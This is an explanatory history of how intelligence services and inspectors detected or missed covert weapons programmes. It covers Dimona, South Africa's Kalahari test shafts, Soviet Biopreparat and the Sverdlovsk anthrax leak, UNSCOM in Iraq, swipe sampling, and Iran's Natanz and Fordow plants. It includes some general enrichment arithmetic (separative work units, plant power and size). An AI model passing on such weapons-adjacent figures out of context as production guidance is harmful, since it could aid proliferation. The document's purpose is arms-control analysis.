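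The first known American report of the Dimona reactor came by chance. In late July 1960, an employee of the company that had installed Israel's small reactor told the American embassy that French workers were building a much larger one near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. Washington sent out questions in October but gave them only "routine" priority.

Israeli and French officials meanwhile gave misleading answers. That September, the American ambassador was flying over the Negev in a helicopter when someone in his party asked about a large building site. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, said it was a textile plant. More than 50 years later, he told Cohen and Burr (2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*) that he had made this up on the spot, with a real textile factory in the area in mind. In November, a member of the French atomic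 energy commission denied that France was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was literally true, since Dimona was not meant to generate electricity.

The cover stories lasted only a few more weeks. Military attachés photographed the site, with the reactor dome visible, and an American nuclear engineer returned from a visit to Israel convinced that it had a secret plutonium project. On 8 December 1960 the US intelligence agencies formally concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". Detection came more than five years after Ben-Gurion's decision and about two years after construction began. Ben-Gurion then changed the cover story, telling parliament on 21 December that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only.

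Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found Dimona a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. This is plausible, because Israel depended on both countries and had built little by then. But the United States had several years to act after December 1960 and did not stop the project. Eisenhower, with weeks left in office, avoided a confrontation. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* shows that President Kennedy insisted on regular inspections, but the American experts who visited in the mid-1960s came away reassured. An article on the history website Bunk dates Israel's first assembled devices to the eve of the June 1967 war. Washington had become less certain of Dimona's purpose as Israel got closer to a bomb, and American reports still treated it as an open question until the late 1960s.

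Other countries' files show the same difficulty. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* compares declassified assessments from Britain and the two Germanys. In 1961 British analysts thought that Israel's nuclear project was partly military and that Israel could test a bomb in 1965 under certain conditions. In 1973, six years after Israel had assembled its first devices, they said only that they could not ignore the possibility that it had the material for a few weapons. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, concluded in 1970 that Israel was able to build a bomb, but its suggestion that Israel already had warheads relied on information from West German government sources. In 1988 East German military intelligence said Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but the Stasi did not accept that figure. West German intelligence was still telling ministers in 1985 that it had found no proof that Israel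 had any warheads.

Britain had an unusual advantage because the heavy water had come from its own surplus. Some British officials wanted to tell the United States about the sale, but the government did not do so.

### South Africa: the shafts in the Kalahari

South Africa mined uranium and had a civilian nuclear industry, so it had an innocent explanation for most of what outsiders could see. In 1974 its government approved work on a nuclear explosive, supposedly for peaceful uses such as mining, and engineers began drilling test shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert.

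A Soviet satellite passed over a South African nuclear test site on 3 and 4 July 1977. In early August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test and asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). American satellites were photographing the site by 12 August, and the pictures showed a tower and other structures suited to a test. The United States, Britain and other countries put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned its preparations.

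It is unclear whether the Soviets relied only on the satellite. They also had a spy in South Africa, and NTI, a nuclear security foundation, thinks they probably put that spy at risk by sharing what they knew. British files suggest that the Americans may already have had pictures of the site, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. But Carter's draft reply to Brezhnev asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, which he probably wouldn't have needed if his own analysts had recognised it.

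Once they knew where to look, analysts could measure the site fairly accurately. In 1978 they estimated from satellite photographs that one shaft was between 169 and 227 metres deep, and its actual depth was 216 metres. They were much less sure about the rest of the programme. The Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013) includes an American assessment from September 1977 that found no evidence that South Africa had produced material for a bomb. This was correct, because the country's enrichment plant did not yield any highly enriched uranium until early 1978. By mid-1978 the intelligence agencies had concluded, on "persuasive but circumstantial evidence", that South Africa was trying to build nuclear weapons and would carry on secretly even if it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could not tell how far it had got.

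South Africa then built its six bombs without a full test. No more than about 250 people worked on the weapons at any one time, in buildings that looked ordinary from above. Late in 1978 the CIA noticed soldiers at the enrichment plant and suspected that they were guarding weapons-grade uranium, but this gave no evidence of finished bombs. In 1990 a US Army major was still asking whether South Africa had the bomb, in a paper for a US military staff college titled *Does South Africa Have a Nuclear Bomb in Its Basement?* (Cobb, 1990). The South Africans had begun taking the bombs apart the year before. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, nearly two years before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993.

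### What outsiders saw and what they missed

The three programmes had the following timelines, as seen from Washington.

| | Soviet Union | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1945 | 1955 | 1974 |
| Early clue | German uranium experts leave for the Soviet Union, 1945 | Talk of an "experimental" reactor, 1958 | Soviet message about a test site, August 1977 |
| Confidence in a weapons programme | First half of 1947 | December 1960, though doubts returned | Mid-1978 |
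| Confidence in a finished bomb | September 1949, from debris | Late 1960s | March 1993, from the government's announcement |
| Main reason for delay | Trust in old surveys of uranium ore | Scattered clues and cover stories | A civilian industry as cover, and no full test |

Large sites were difficult to hide for long once there were satellites and spy planes. The Soviet government put its bomb factories in closed cities that appeared on no map, and banned aircraft from flying over them. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that it even moved its first plutonium plant to a lakeside because cooling towers would have given off clouds of steam. By 1965, American intelligence had nevertheless identified every Soviet centre for making plutonium or enriched uranium. It apparently missed some of the institutes and component factories in ordinary cities, which had no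 distinctive signature.

Learning what the plants produced was much harder. Analysts could use photographs and studies of the power grid to estimate how much electricity a Soviet enrichment plant used. To work out how much uranium it enriched, they also had to know how efficient the machinery was, and for that they needed a source inside. The Soviets opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. That year, analysts still judged that the Soviets were unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, which use far less power than the older method. When an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project went home and patented the design, the Soviets did not object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it.

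Open-air tests were the easiest part of a nuclear programme to detect, but they provided evidence only after the bomb had worked. Detection became harder after 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. The Soviets gradually learned to keep radioactive gas from leaking out, so American analysts lost their best source on Soviet bomb design. South Africa and Israel showed that a state could build a simple arsenal without an acknowledged test.

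One possible test remains in dispute. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to spot nuclear explosions, recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. US intelligence considered whether Israel, South Africa or both had set off a bomb. A White House study cast doubt on whether the flash was a nuclear explosion, but *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) quotes an intelligence official who called that study a "whitewash". Nobody has produced debris that settles the matter, and no government has admitted to a test.

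## Biological weapons programmes, 1972–2026

Biological weapons programmes have been even harder to find than nuclear ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn how large it was until senior scientists began to defect in 1989. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a far smaller programme from United Nations inspectors for four years, even though they had the right to search the country.

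### Why there is so little to see

A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria uses much the same equipment as one that makes vaccines. It doesn't use an unusual amount of power or produce a heat signature like a plutonium reactor's. It can also be small. Iraq told inspectors that it had 10 people working on biological weapons at the end of 1985 and about 18 after the work moved to a new site in 1987, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

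Bacteria also multiply, which undermines the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on. Replacing a tonne of plutonium takes a reactor and several years. But a state can destroy its stock of bacteria before an inspection and grow more from a small sample, so an empty storeroom is little evidence that it has disarmed.

Almost every country also has good reasons to handle dangerous microbes. Hospitals diagnose infections, vets vaccinate cattle, and armies study diseases that an enemy might use against them. During its build-up, Iraq took over a plant that made foot-and-mouth vaccine and kept the vaccine work going alongside the weapons work. UN inspectors listed 79 Iraqi sites to monitor for biological activity, including diagnostic laboratories and suppliers of ordinary equipment, but thought only nine needed the closest watch. Outsiders can know about the building, the staff and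 the equipment and still not know what the work is for. The same is true of cyber weapons, which programmers write on ordinary computers.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the first states to sign, already had a programme that, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, grew out of a recommendation to military leaders in 1928.

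In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production facilities, including a dozen major complexes, with about half the staff working on new weapons and half on cures. By the 1980s Biopreparat was responsible for most Soviet biotechnology. This made it a much better cover than an empty front company, because visitors could see real products and foreign suppliers had real orders to fill.

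A directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side of the programme, and a commission responsible for the arms industry supervised the whole programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. He counted 40,000 people in Biopreparat (about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers), 15,000 in five military institutes and 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a lower estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions. The estimates may differ partly because Alibek seems to have included Biopreparat's civilian staff. Even on the lower estimate, the programme had about a hundred times as many people as South Africa's nuclear weapons team.

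### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it by touching or eating infected ones or by breathing in the spores. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region since before 1917 and sheep and cattle south of the city were dying of it.

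Local officials also acted as if the story were true. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and they confiscated and burned it at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Health workers vaccinated most of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Many of the doctors and officials may have believed the story.

American analysts looked closely at their satellite images and intercepts from the spring of 1979 only after news of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980. According to the National Security Archive, this material showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had therefore held useful evidence of the accident for most of a year without examining it closely.

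American officials concluded that the compound had released anthrax spores into the air. Soviet officials continued to deny it, and in 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to defend the official account. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, as one would expect from bad meat. Several of the American scientists who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

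One of these scientists was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been asking since before 1986 to take independent investigators to the city. His team got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. The investigators checked the names against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They then interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead to find out where each person had been in early April 1979.

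The investigators knew where 66 of the patients had lived and worked. Of these, 57 had probably spent their days within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres from the compound.

Meselson and colleagues concluded from patients' movements and wind records that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April. Five of the patients were army reservists who normally lived and worked elsewhere, but had attended daytime classes that began that day at a neighbouring army base. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the city's airport recorded wind blowing along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of its readings showed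 wind from that direction.

Some Russian officials still had doubts, partly because they expected a leak to cause far more cases close to the compound than farther away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a drifting cloud spreads out as it thins, reaching more people at lower doses, so cases need not fall steeply with distance. If infected meat had caused the outbreak, animals would have fallen ill first. Soviet documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April, three days after the release.

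The investigators estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. No accounting system could have detected so small a loss, and without the deaths outsiders would have had nothing to find.

Their study established where and when the release happened, but not what staff at the compound were doing with anthrax. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine. In May 1992 the Russian press quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Alibek later told PBS Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Frontline reported that Western inspectors had still not been allowed into the site.

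### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, was the first senior scientist to leave the Soviet programme. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and told British officials that the programme was much larger than they had suspected. Alibek followed in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed this from a more senior position. He had also run one of the largest Soviet production plants, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

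Detection took about 16 years, measured from the founding of Biopreparat to Pasechnik's defection in 1989. Outsiders had suspected a programme since at least 1980, but their suspicions centred on one military compound, and they knew little about the network of civilian institutes. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had long since developed and stockpiled the weapons, so the warning came too late to prevent it.

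Surprisingly, nobody so senior had come forward earlier. If each of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had had a one in 1,000 chance of going to a rival, about nine would have gone. Some presumably did not know the purpose of their work, though staff did pick up secrets from military colleagues in casual conversation. It probably mattered more that Soviet citizens could seldom travel abroad and had good reason to fear for their families if they defected. A large workforce is therefore much less likely to expose a secret programme in a state that controls who may leave.

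The British and American governments at first raised Pasechnik's information with Moscow privately. In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research. The encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* cites the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who conclude that officials did not obey the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account of their book, states that the programme continued at least into the 1990s. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to its biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

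### Iraq and the missing growth medium

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the biological, chemical and missile work, and kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Western governments already suspected that Iraq had biological weapons, and some American troops had received anthrax vaccine before the fighting. But Iraq told UNSCOM in 1992, and again in March 1995, that it had only ever run a small defensive research project with 10 staff.

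In 1991 Iraq had also destroyed weapons and materials without inspectors present, which made its claims very hard to check. It sometimes used the destruction as cover. For example, it said it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, which helped hide that it had been making its own missile engines.

UNSCOM found its best evidence of biological weapons in trade records. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and hospitals need modest amounts of it to diagnose infections. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991 and that inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, which left about 20 tonnes unexplained. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the amount in dispute at 17 tonnes.

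In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew and tried to compare what Iraq had bought with what it still had and what it could reasonably have used. Iraq had bought far more growth medium than it needed for medical purposes. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that the review strengthened suspicions about a factory called Al Hakam. Iraq produced documents to account for the medium, but inspectors showed that they were forgeries, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity. When the evidence appeared in March 1995, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for an end to sanctions. It convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

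On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting any of them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen many of Iraq's secret weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq invited the head of UNSCOM back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for hiding information from its own ministers. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration it had made two weeks earlier and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. Three days later UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

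Iraq made its main admission about the programme five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing it. The inspectors' work on growth medium had made Iraq's old story impossible to defend, and Iraq also hoped that a partial confession would help to end sanctions. The defection was probably decisive in getting Iraq to admit that it had filled weapons, since its declaration of 4 August had still left this out.

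Iraq later said that it first adopted a policy of acquiring biological weapons in 1974 and restarted the work in 1985 after an early failure. It first admitted to the programme about ten years after the restart. For the last four of those years, it was under the most intrusive inspections that any country had yet faced. Between April and October 1995, UNSCOM's biological team made more than 150 visits, over 20 of them to Al Hakam, and had cameras running at three sites. These measures could show whether Iraq was misusing a plant at the time, but helped much less in establishing what it had done there before 1991.

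Inspectors could apply the same kind of accounting to AI chips by comparing a country's imports with the chips it can show in civilian data centres. This would be easier than accounting for growth medium, which laboratories use up, because chips can still be counted after years of use.

In 1999 UNSCOM reported that it could not verify Iraq's biological declaration or draw up a material balance, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999). Iraq may have been unable by then to prove what it had destroyed. In 2003 American and British leaders wrongly took such gaps in the accounting as signs of surviving weapons.

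### Why the convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA's and does not require states to open any laboratory to foreigners. Its negotiators wanted a quick agreement in 1972, and many governments doubted that anyone could verify it. The treaty also bans agents according to their purpose. A state may keep dangerous bacteria for medical or protective reasons, so an inspector who found some would still have to establish how the state meant to use them.

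A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the five permanent members can veto any action against themselves or their allies. The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* records only one such complaint, which Russia made in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine. Since the 1980s governments have also agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many submit nothing, and nobody checks what the others submit.

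After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, governments tried to add a verification system. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol in Geneva that would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, including at an undeclared site.

In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told negotiators that the United States could not support the draft protocol. His government argued that the proposed inspection visits would not catch a determined cheat, since a laboratory could look innocent during a visit. It also feared that inspectors would learn secrets from American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Supporters of the protocol, including many of America's allies, replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. But they did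 not think an agreement without the United States was worth much, and the talks collapsed.

Iraq's record gives some support to both positions. UNSCOM could inspect without notice, had the Security Council's backing and could recommend whether sanctions should end, yet it still needed four years to expose the programme. The protocol would have given its inspectors much weaker powers. But declarations gave UNSCOM something to check, and Iraq's lies drew attention to the growth medium. The protocol might have worked similarly against a careless state, though probably not against one that bought little from abroad, like the Soviet Union.

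### Proposals and accusations since 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The announcement surprised specialists, because American governments had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening. But *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on a disarmament specialist's blog, The Trench, found little substance in the plan.

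AI could help to search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for anomalies. Software that checked every new image of Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have flagged the roadblocks months before the press did, but it would not have revealed what was inside Compound 19. Better analysis cannot replace access, and the proposal did not settle whether states would have to admit inspectors or hand over data about their laboratories.

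By December 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention had 189 member states but still no way to verify compliance. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, raised the lack of verification with a working group in Geneva that is trying to strengthen the treaty. He also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to obtain.

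Because there is no international inspectorate, the main public findings come from national governments. In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) discussed China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It was firmest about North Korea, which it judged to have a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It believed that North Korea had possessed biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. It also found that China's military had continued research with possible weapons uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI (Washington Times, 2025). Such reports draw on secret intelligence, so other governments largely have to take them on trust.

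Russia has also made accusations. In June 2026 its defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and other diseases. The map is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because public health laboratories study the same microbes. Investigators had found no support for Russia's earlier allegations.

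The death of a plague researcher in Siberia in the autumn of 2026 showed how little governments can demand to know about a foreign laboratory. The 28-year-old, who worked at a plague institute in Irkutsk, died of an infection that early reports suggested was pneumonic plague, which spreads through the air. Some Soviet plague institutes had worked on weapons, but no public evidence links this death to such work. Foreign governments heard of it within days, while news of Sverdlovsk took most of a year to reach the Western press. The United States told Moscow that withholding details went against its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). By mid-October Russian officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the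 heart of a Russian mystery* (2026).

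## Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, 1991–2026

The IAEA inspected Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year during the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. In the summer of 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers learned that it had been enriching uranium at the same centre and building two large enrichment plants elsewhere. Governments responded by giving the IAEA better tools, which work very well in buildings that inspectors can enter. But inspectors still usually need a spy, an exile group or a satellite to find hidden sites. By late 2026 they could enter almost none of the relevant sites in Iran and none in North Korea.

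### What safeguards missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, which obliged it to declare all its nuclear material. The IAEA inspectors' job was to check that this material was still where Iraq said it was. At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, they mostly counted the fuel for research reactors, and they had no routine right to look inside the buildings next door. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had never done so and had no intelligence to tell it where to look.

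In some of those other buildings, Iraqi engineers were testing electromagnetic separators. These machines fire a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The Manhattan Project had used the method at Oak Ridge, but it consumed so much electricity that the Americans soon stopped using it for large-scale enrichment. Western analysts watching for centrifuge parts did not expect anyone to revive it.

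An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war told the Americans about the separators. On 28 June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work nine days later but called it peaceful. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi officials detained the team in the car park for four days.

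Safeguards had also come close to missing a diversion of declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel under IAEA safeguards at Tuwaitha. The IAEA checked the fuel that November and found it in place, because the engineers had not yet cut it up. They hoped to have a bomb within months, and because inspections were half a year apart, the diversion might have gone unnoticed for most of that time. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected.

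### Swipe samples and the Additional Protocol

Work with uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. Inspectors collect them by wiping surfaces with clean cotton squares about ten centimetres across, then seal each cloth in two bags to keep out other particles. They send the samples to several laboratories without saying which country the samples came from. Technicians find individual uranium particles and use a mass spectrometer to measure how much of each isotope they contain. A uranium oxide particle one micrometre wide weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, which is enough to tell natural uranium, with 0.7% uranium-235, from bomb material, with 90%.

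In 1992, IAEA sampling contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium production. North Korea said that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium in separated plutonium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared waste sites seen in American satellite images, but North Korea refused.

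The IAEA made swipe sampling routine in 1996, and in 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary safeguards. A state with a protocol in force must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice to check the declarations or look for undeclared work. Inspectors already at a nuclear site need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building there, which would have let them into the buildings that were closed to them at Tuwaitha.

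The IAEA also changed Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must report a new plant. Originally, a state did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could legally build almost all of the plant in secret. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

The protocol's weakness is that states choose whether to accept it. More than 140 have done so, but Iran applied it only from late 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board on Iran, warns that the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities until Iran applies the protocol again.

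### The opposite error in 2003

American analysts had underestimated Iraq in 1991 and were determined not to do so again. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The American-led search team that followed concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

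The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy abroad. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew far more about centrifuges, pointed out that they matched the dimensions of an Iraqi artillery rocket. The case also included documents about a uranium purchase from Niger, but the IAEA showed that they were crude forgeries. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

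The United States had few sources with direct knowledge of Iraqi programmes. After UN inspectors left in December 1998, it depended on technical data and other countries' intelligence services, as Hansen explains. A government that receives an agent's reports second-hand can't easily judge his motives. This is how the claims about mobile biological laboratories made by "Curve Ball", an agent run by Germany, survived despite unresolved doubts.

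Analysts can also easily count one poor source several times. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq has restarted its programme and receives three reports, each twice as likely to appear if it has as if it has not. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 89%. If all three repeat one informant, it should rise only to 67%, and if he invented the story, it should not rise at all.

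Iraq had earlier deceived inspectors, including by destroying weapons without inspectors present, which made innocent explanations for missing records hard to believe. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he feared Iran and did not want to look defenceless. But accounts of old programmes have gaps even when a state cooperates. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) reports that South Africa gave the IAEA its production records and let it interview staff and visit any relevant site. The inspectors still could not reduce the uncertainty in its stock of highly enriched uranium much below 25 kilograms, about enough for one bomb.

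Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had the best evidence available. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American leaders gave this little weight, partly because the agency had missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s. But by 2003 it had better methods and much wider access, so its failure to find anything was considerably stronger evidence than it had been in 1990.

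### Why centrifuges are easier to hide

Iran, Libya and North Korea turned to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed so that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds in a cascade.

Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To calculate it, they give uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235 the value

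V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed to turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste is then

P × V(product) + T × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.35% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 180 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark for one bomb, so material for ten bombs a year takes about 45,000 SWU.

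The centrifuge plant in the National Academies' comparison, which covers 10,000 square metres and draws 300 kilowatts, was this size. It would hold about 10,000 machines and use nearly 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, which pumps the gas through thousands of porous barriers, uses about 2,400. A diffusion plant with the same output would therefore need about 12 megawatts, roughly 40 times as much as the centrifuge plant but far less than the 250 megawatts of heat from the equivalent reactor.

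A hidden centrifuge plant still needs uranium. The National Research Council estimates that making ten bombs a year takes 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium, and satellites can easily identify the mines and mills that supply it. But a state with a civilian nuclear industry has such mines anyway. It can also start from uranium it has already enriched, which greatly reduces the size of the hidden plant.

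### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington and named a secret nuclear site at Natanz, in central Iran. American officials later said they had already known about it, and the source of the exiles' information is still disputed. Independent analysts used commercial satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant that December. When the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, he saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls meant for some 50,000.

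Iran argued that it had broken no rule at Natanz, because it still followed the original Code 3.1 and had not yet brought in nuclear material. But it had broken the rules elsewhere by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which it described as a watch factory. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there for months while workers renovated the building. The swipe samples that inspectors took in August 2003 still contained enriched uranium, and Iran admitted the tests in October.

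Some of the particles were highly enriched, which looked like proof that Iran had made bomb material. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts. Two years later the IAEA compared the particles with centrifuge parts from Pakistan and found that most of the evidence supported Iran's explanation. Inspectors can use swipe samples to identify material that has touched a surface, but not necessarily to determine who enriched it or where.

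Iran had started work on centrifuges in 1985, 17 years before the programme became public. The plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, was discovered at a much earlier stage. Iran told the IAEA on 21 September 2009 that it was building a second plant, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the location. Their intelligence services had been watching the tunnels for several years but had waited until they were confident of the purpose. The detection was timely, because Fordow did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after the announcement.

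Fordow's size suggested that it was meant for weapons. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges there, each producing roughly one separative work unit (SWU) a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year, so Fordow could have supplied only about 3% of one reactor's fuel. But it could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in about 18 months, or much faster by starting with low-enriched uranium from Natanz. President Obama called the plant's size inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

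### The Khan network and Libya

Iran had bought its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 from the network of A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment plants. Libya became a customer in the 1990s and ordered equipment for about 10,000 centrifuges. Khan's associates had the parts made by firms in several countries and shipped them through Dubai. Some of the firms did not know what the parts were for.

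According to Hansen, the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman inside the network in 2000. He and his associates supplied information about its customers, and the CIA sabotaged some of the equipment before delivery. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already been negotiating secretly since March, but the seizure made it hard for its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to keep the enrichment work out of the talks. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes.

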